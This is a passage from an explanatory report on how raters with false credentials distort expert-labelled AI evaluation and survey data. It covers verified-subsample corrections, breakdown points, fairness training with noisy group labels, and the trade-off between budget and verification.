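The way the organisers selected questions helps explain why there were so many errors. Before sending a question to reviewers, they gave it to leading AI models and rejected it if the models' answers matched the reference answer. This removes easy questions but keeps nearly every question with a wrong reference answer, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

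Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and get the answer wrong on 50 of them. The models correctly answer 70% of the 950 sound questions, and removing those leaves 285. The models don't match any of the 50 wrong answers, so all 50 remain, and the share of questions with a wrong answer rises from 5% to about 15%. Impostors caused most of the wrong labels in the example with five raters, but here every contributor is a genuine expert who is right 95% of the time. The reviewers then have to find the 50 wrong answers, and a few minutes per question may not be enough.

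Auditors therefore can't tell from the answers alone how many contributors had false credentials. A benchmark would have an error rate of 18% if all its contributors were genuine experts and 18% of their answers were wrong. It would have the same rate if 80% of the questions came from genuine experts who were wrong 10% of the time and 20% came from impostors who were wrong half the time. Even an audit that found no errors wouldn't show that every contributor was an expert, since impostors can also answer correctly.

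There is no public evidence that false credentials caused a measured error in HealthBench, GDPval, GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam. The accounts of Scale AI describe unchecked degrees and bad work but don't trace either to a benchmark score, and the audits of Humanity's Last Exam measured wrong answers without checking who wrote them. To test for a link, somebody would need to check the credentials of the people who wrote a set of questions and see whether those with false credentials were wrong more often on questions of similar difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam would be easier to start with than a benchmark whose experts are anonymous, because it publishes its contributors' names.

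## Correcting results with a verified subsample

A project that can't afford to check all its raters can check some of them and use the results to estimate the error among the rest. In the chatbot company's original survey, 298 people claimed to be UK nurses, and 36.6% of them agreed that a chatbot should advise patients on insulin doses. Only 100 of the 298 were nurses, but the company doesn't know that. It can estimate how many were nurses by independently checking the claims of some of the 298, who are called a verified subsample.

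### Checking part of the pool

The company could draw 100 of the 298 at random, look up each person's registration and send a code to their hospital email address. If it checked only people whose records were easy to find, it would mostly check real nurses and wrongly conclude that nearly everyone had told the truth. Even with a random draw and full cooperation, its estimate of the valid share v would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

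Choosing the verified subsample at random within strata can make the correction more efficient. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, simulated studies that measure waist size in everyone and abdominal fat directly in only some people. When the directly measured group was 10% of the sample, choosing it at random within strata was 31% more efficient on average than choosing it at random from the whole sample. When it was 40%, the gain was only 10%. The chatbot company could draw separate subsamples from people who came through social media and through a nursing newsletter, then weight the two results by the size of each group.

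People can fail a check without having lied. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, describe a 1996 American health survey whose interviewers asked to see insurance cards. Only about 77% of people who reported private insurance could show a card, but some of the others may have been insured and lost theirs.

Other people won't cooperate at all. Suppose the company confirms 30 of the 100 as nurses and finds that 45 gave false details, while 25 never reply. Leaving out the 25 puts v at 30 out of 75, or 40%. But people who ignore a check may be very different from those who comply. If none of the 25 are nurses, v is 30%, and if all of them are, it is 55%. In simulations for *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025), estimates that weren't adjusted for how people had entered the validated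 group were badly biased.

The company can narrow the range by picking ten of the 25 at random and trying harder to verify them, for example by phoning, paying for their time or accepting a ward manager's confirmation. If two of the ten are nurses, it can estimate that five of the 25 are nurses, which puts v at 35%.

### The correction formula

As in the earlier calculation, the observed average m is vμ₁ + (1 − v)μ₀, where μ₁ is the nurses' average and μ₀ the impostors'. Rearranging this gives the nurses' average:

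μ₁ = (m − (1 − v)μ₀) / v

With m at 36.6%, v at 0.336 and μ₀ at 50%, the formula gives (0.366 − 0.332) / 0.336, or about 10%, which is the true figure. If the company had estimated v at 0.45 instead, it would have gotten about 20%. The table shows how the answer changes with both inputs.

| Valid share (v) | If 40% of impostors agree | If 50% of impostors agree | If 60% of impostors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
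| 0.336 | 30% | 10% | −10% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 35% | 34% |

The −10% is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. Most wrong inputs don't produce an impossible result. If the company left out the 25 people who didn't reply, it would set v at 0.40 and report 16.5%, which looks reasonable.

The correction becomes less reliable as v falls. An error of one point in μ₀ changes the corrected result by (1 − v)/v points, which is about 0.1 points when v is 0.90 and 2 points when v is 0.336. Random error in m grows too, because the formula divides it by v. The company's 298 responses give m a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which becomes 16 points after the correction, even if v and μ₀ are exact.

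The company can estimate μ₀ from the answers of people who failed the check. It could instead average the answers of the nurses it confirmed. In a large pool with the same mix of people and 100 checked at random, that average would have a margin of about 10 points. The correction would have a margin of about 26 points, because the company would estimate both v and μ₀ from the same 100 people. The correction does better when v is high. If 90% of a large pool were nurses, the correction would have a margin of about 4 points, compared with about 6 for the average.

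Someone who has only a published average can also use the formula to see how much impostors could have changed it, by trying several plausible values of v and μ₀, as in the table.

A researcher can carry this uncertainty into a final result by repeating the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* gives a hepatitis C example in which 61% of the recorded diagnoses in a checked subsample were correct, with a 95% interval of 51% to 73%. The researchers then simulated every patient's true status 1,000 times and reported the spread of the resulting estimates instead of a single corrected number.

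### When only a range is possible

Sometimes nobody knows how impostors answered. The company can then try the two extremes, in which all of them agreed or none did. The nurses' average must lie between

(m − (1 − v)) / v and m / v

and also between 0% and 100%. If v is 0.90, the range is 30% to 41%, which is still useful. If v is 0.45, it is 0% to 81%. At 0.336 the range covers everything from 0% to 100%, so the survey alone reveals nothing about the share of nurses who agree. Statisticians call the level of error at which this happens a breakdown point, a term that *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995. For this question the company reaches it when impostors make up about 63% of its sample.

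A larger survey wouldn't narrow the range, because the range is already calculated as if m and v were exact. To narrow it, the company needs either a higher valid share or some evidence about the impostors' answers.

### Several groups at once

Suppose the company also surveys doctors and members of the public, and some people claim to belong to the wrong group. It can use a verified subsample to build a table comparing the groups people claimed with their actual groups.

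| Claimed to be | Really nurses | Really doctors | Really neither | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | 60% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| A doctor | 10% | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Each row gives an equation. If N, D and P are the true averages for nurses, doctors and the public, the first row is 0.6N + 0.1D + 0.3P = 23%. Solving the three equations gives 10% for nurses, 20% for doctors and 50% for the public. Doctors were therefore twice as likely as nurses to agree, although the uncorrected results for the two groups were almost equal.

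Here the errors hid most of a difference, but random errors can have other effects too, although researchers often assume they can't. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists some of them. With more than two categories, errors can bias a particular comparison in either direction. They can also create a false link between two answers on one questionnaire if the same people get both wrong.

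The calculation also assumes that people who lie about their group answer like honest members of their real group. The men who posed as women in the phone-case study didn't answer like other men. If members of the public who pose as nurses agree 80% of the time instead of 50%, the company will subtract too little and overestimate the nurses' agreement.

### When the error depends on the answer

In the original survey, the claim to be a nurse was true for 10 of the 109 people who agreed (9%) and 90 of the 189 who disagreed (48%).

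This matters if the company tries to correct its result by weighting each person by the probability that their claim is true. If it gives everyone a weight of 34%, the weights cancel out and the average stays at 36.6%. If it instead uses 9% for people who agreed and 48% for those who didn't, it gets the right answer, which is that 10 out of 100 nurses agree. To find those two figures, it has to check the claims of people who gave each answer.

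*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) examines the same problem in lending, where a bank may have to estimate applicants' race from where they live. Weighting by the estimated probabilities gives a biased result if race and loan approval are related among people in the same area. Assigning each person to their most likely group adds another source of bias. In the nurse example, this would classify all 298 people as impostors, because each has only a 34% chance of being a nurse.

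In *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes*, Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues (2026) compared how 11,180 Americans described their diet with what they reported eating on one or two days. Of those who called themselves vegetarian, 68% had reported eating meat, poultry or fish. Such a short record doesn't prove what anyone usually eats, and some of these people may define "vegetarian" more loosely than the researchers did.

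The researchers then estimated the odds of low bone density among vegetarians relative to other people, where 1 means no difference. Using people's own descriptions, they got 1.11. The error rates in those descriptions differed between people with and without low bone density, and a correction that allowed for this gave 1.33 (interval 0.64 to 2.65), which is consistent with no effect. A correction that assumed equal error rates gave 2.16 (interval 1.06 to 4.94), which looks like evidence that the diet is harmful. For this outcome, assuming equal error rates gave a result further from 1.33 than the uncorrected figure was.

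Checking only the people who claim an attribute removes false claims but misses people who have the attribute and don't say so. Denteh and Nguimkeu show that an analysis of the remaining data can still be badly biased and can even reverse the direction of a relationship. In a Ghanaian survey that asked people who said they had health insurance to show their cards, the usual methods linked education to higher enrolment, while the corrected methods linked it to lower enrolment. The corrected methods need a variable that affects whether people report insurance but not whether they have it, such as interview length. Such a variable can be hard to find.

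### Training models with wrong group labels

Developers sometimes require a model to treat groups equally, for example to flag posts by men and by women at the same rate. If some people in the training data have the wrong group label, the model may treat the claimed groups equally but not the real ones.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, proved a limit on how much wrong group labels can distort flagging rates. Suppose 20% of the people in each real group have the wrong label, the labelled groups are still the right size, and no labelled group has a flagging rate above the overall rate. Then no real group's rate can exceed the overall rate by more than 20 percentage points. That 20-point excess is the worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the posts where they distort the rates most.

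A 20-point limit is too loose for most purposes, so Wang and colleagues also developed two stricter training methods. The first makes the model meet the requirement for every possible set of groups within a stated distance of the labelled ones. The second uses a kind of verified subsample, a small dataset with both claimed and true groups, to estimate how often each label is wrong. They tested both methods on census and credit-card data after randomly changing 10% to 50% of the group labels. On average, models trained with either method met the fairness requirement at every level of error, while models trained the ordinary way violated it more as errors increased. However, both methods led models to make more mistakes overall, especially the first.

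These guarantees depend on either a correct limit on the error or a small dataset that resembles the main one. A subsample of people willing to send a passport may not resemble the main dataset.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, extended the first method to models that rank items, for example ranking images by how likely they are to be fake. They used existing AI models to estimate the amount of label error, which saves the cost of checking people but makes the guarantee depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

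*FairSplit* (2026) suggests that a missing group label can do less harm than a wrong one. On a dataset of celebrity photos, ordinary training produced a gap of 52.8 points between two groups. The paper's method reduced the gap to 28.0 points when 30% of the group labels were missing, but it didn't help when 30% were wrong (53.1 points). A project that doubts a rater's claim may therefore do better to record the attribute as unknown. However, the experiment removed labels at random, while a project may mostly doubt claims from one group.

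Impostors can also make judgements less accurate, and this is worse if they all claim to belong to the same group. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) compares spreading errors evenly across two groups with concentrating the same total in one. In its example, the model must have the same error rates for both groups. When all the errors are in one group, only rules that ignore the data meet this requirement exactly, because any rule that uses the labels will be wrong more often for the group with bad labels. A real project would probably tolerate a small difference.

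### Repairing a trusted set

A company that finds impostors among the people who made its trusted set has to decide what to do with their labels. Annotation teams interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) described choosing between removing every label on a doubtful item and removing every label from a doubtful rater. Removing all of a confirmed impostor's labels is the obvious choice, but it is harder to know what to do about people the company never checked.

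The safest option is to have verified nurses label everything again, but this costs the most. The company can reduce the expense by removing the unverified raters' votes and seeing which labels change. Suppose two verified nurses called an answer unsafe, while a third verified nurse and two unverified raters called it safe. Removing the unverified votes changes the majority label from "safe" to "unsafe".

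Dropping every item like this would be quick, but it would remove many of the difficult cases on which real nurses disagree. Models would then score higher because the test had become easier. Sending these items to more verified nurses would be better, though it still wouldn't find items that the verified nurses got wrong.

Another option is to keep the unverified votes but give them less weight. Suppose an unverified person has a 34% chance of being a nurse, nurses are right 90% of the time, and impostors guess. The person's vote is then right about 63% of the time. With the logarithmic weights from the earlier voting example, it should count about a quarter as much as a verified nurse's vote. As before, this fails if the impostors copy the same chatbot.

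*REALM* (2026) describes a way to estimate each rater's reliability while training a model, without checking anyone's credentials. In a simulation with one reliable rater and nine who answered almost at random, the method raised accuracy on one set of test questions by 32.3 percentage points compared with training that weighted all labels equally. Raters who answer at random are relatively easy to identify, so the gain could be much smaller with impostors who make consistent mistakes.

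If the trusted data rank AI models, the company should also check whether a few people could change the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. On MT-bench, which used expert raters and carefully designed questions, it took 92 of 3,355. Nothing suggests that impostors cast those votes, but when two models are that close, even one impostor could decide which comes first.

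Results can change for reasons other than impostors. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid some or all of the group labels used to train models and found that the recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed and data sample changed the recommendation in 53.8%. The chatbot company could make a similar comparison by removing the unverified raters and, separately, repeatedly removing the same number of raters at random. If the ranking changes about as often in both cases, the company can infer little about the unverified raters from the change.

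### More raters or better checks

Suppose the company pays £30 for each person who completes the survey, and a full check costs £10 per applicant. It can spend its whole budget on unverified people, or check applicants first and survey only the nurses. When 34% of applicants are nurses, it has to check about three applicants to find one nurse, so each verified response costs about £60. Suppose also that 10% of nurses and 50% of impostors agree with the statement, and that the check is always right. In the table, "typical error" combines the error from impostors with random sampling error.

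| Budget | Nurses among applicants | Unverified people surveyed | Typical error | Verified nurses surveyed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | 34% | 100 | 27 points | 50 | 4 points |
| £30,000 | 34% | 1,000 | 27 points | 500 | 1.3 points |
| £3,000 | 99% | 100 | 3.1 points | 75 | 3.5 points |
| £300,000 | 99% | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 7,500 | 0.3 points |

When most applicants are impostors, verification is far better even though it halves the sample. When 99% are nurses, a small survey does slightly better without verification, but a large survey does better with it, because random error is then so small that even 1% of impostors matters.

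Refusals weaken the case for verification only slightly in the first row. If half the genuine nurses ignored the check and the company still spent £10 on each, it would survey about 33 nurses, with a typical error of about 5 points. This assumes the nurses who refuse have the same opinions as the others.

The company could also combine cheap and expensive raters. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a formula for doing this when the goal is an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that verified nurses would call safe. A cheap rater judges every answer, and an expensive one judges a random fraction p of them to correct the cheap rater's errors. For yes/no judgements, the best fraction is

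p = √( (c/C) × d / (V − d) )

where c and C are the costs of a cheap and an expensive judgement, d is how often the two raters disagree, and V is the variance of the expensive rater's judgements, which is 0.25 if half of them are "yes". If a cheap judgement costs £1, an expensive one £5, and the raters disagree on 10% of answers, the verified nurses should judge about 37% of them. If they disagree on more than about 21%, the cheap ratings aren't worth buying.

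In the earlier pool where 60% of raters were nurses and the rest guessed, a randomly chosen rater would disagree with a verified nurse about 31% of the time. At that rate and these prices, the company should use only verified nurses. But it would first need a small trial in which verified nurses and unverified raters judge some of the same answers, to measure how often they disagree.

A project may be able to pay for verification by buying fewer repeat labels. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) found that they could skip more than 35% of the repeat labels on two image datasets and keep more than 99.9% of the majority labels the same, though the majority could still have been wrong.

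Reviewing raters' work instead of verifying who they are can take more effort than it seems. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) estimates that if a rater compares 1,000 pairs of AI answers a week, an expert may need to review several hundred of them to judge the rater's quality, because in many pairs neither answer is clearly better.
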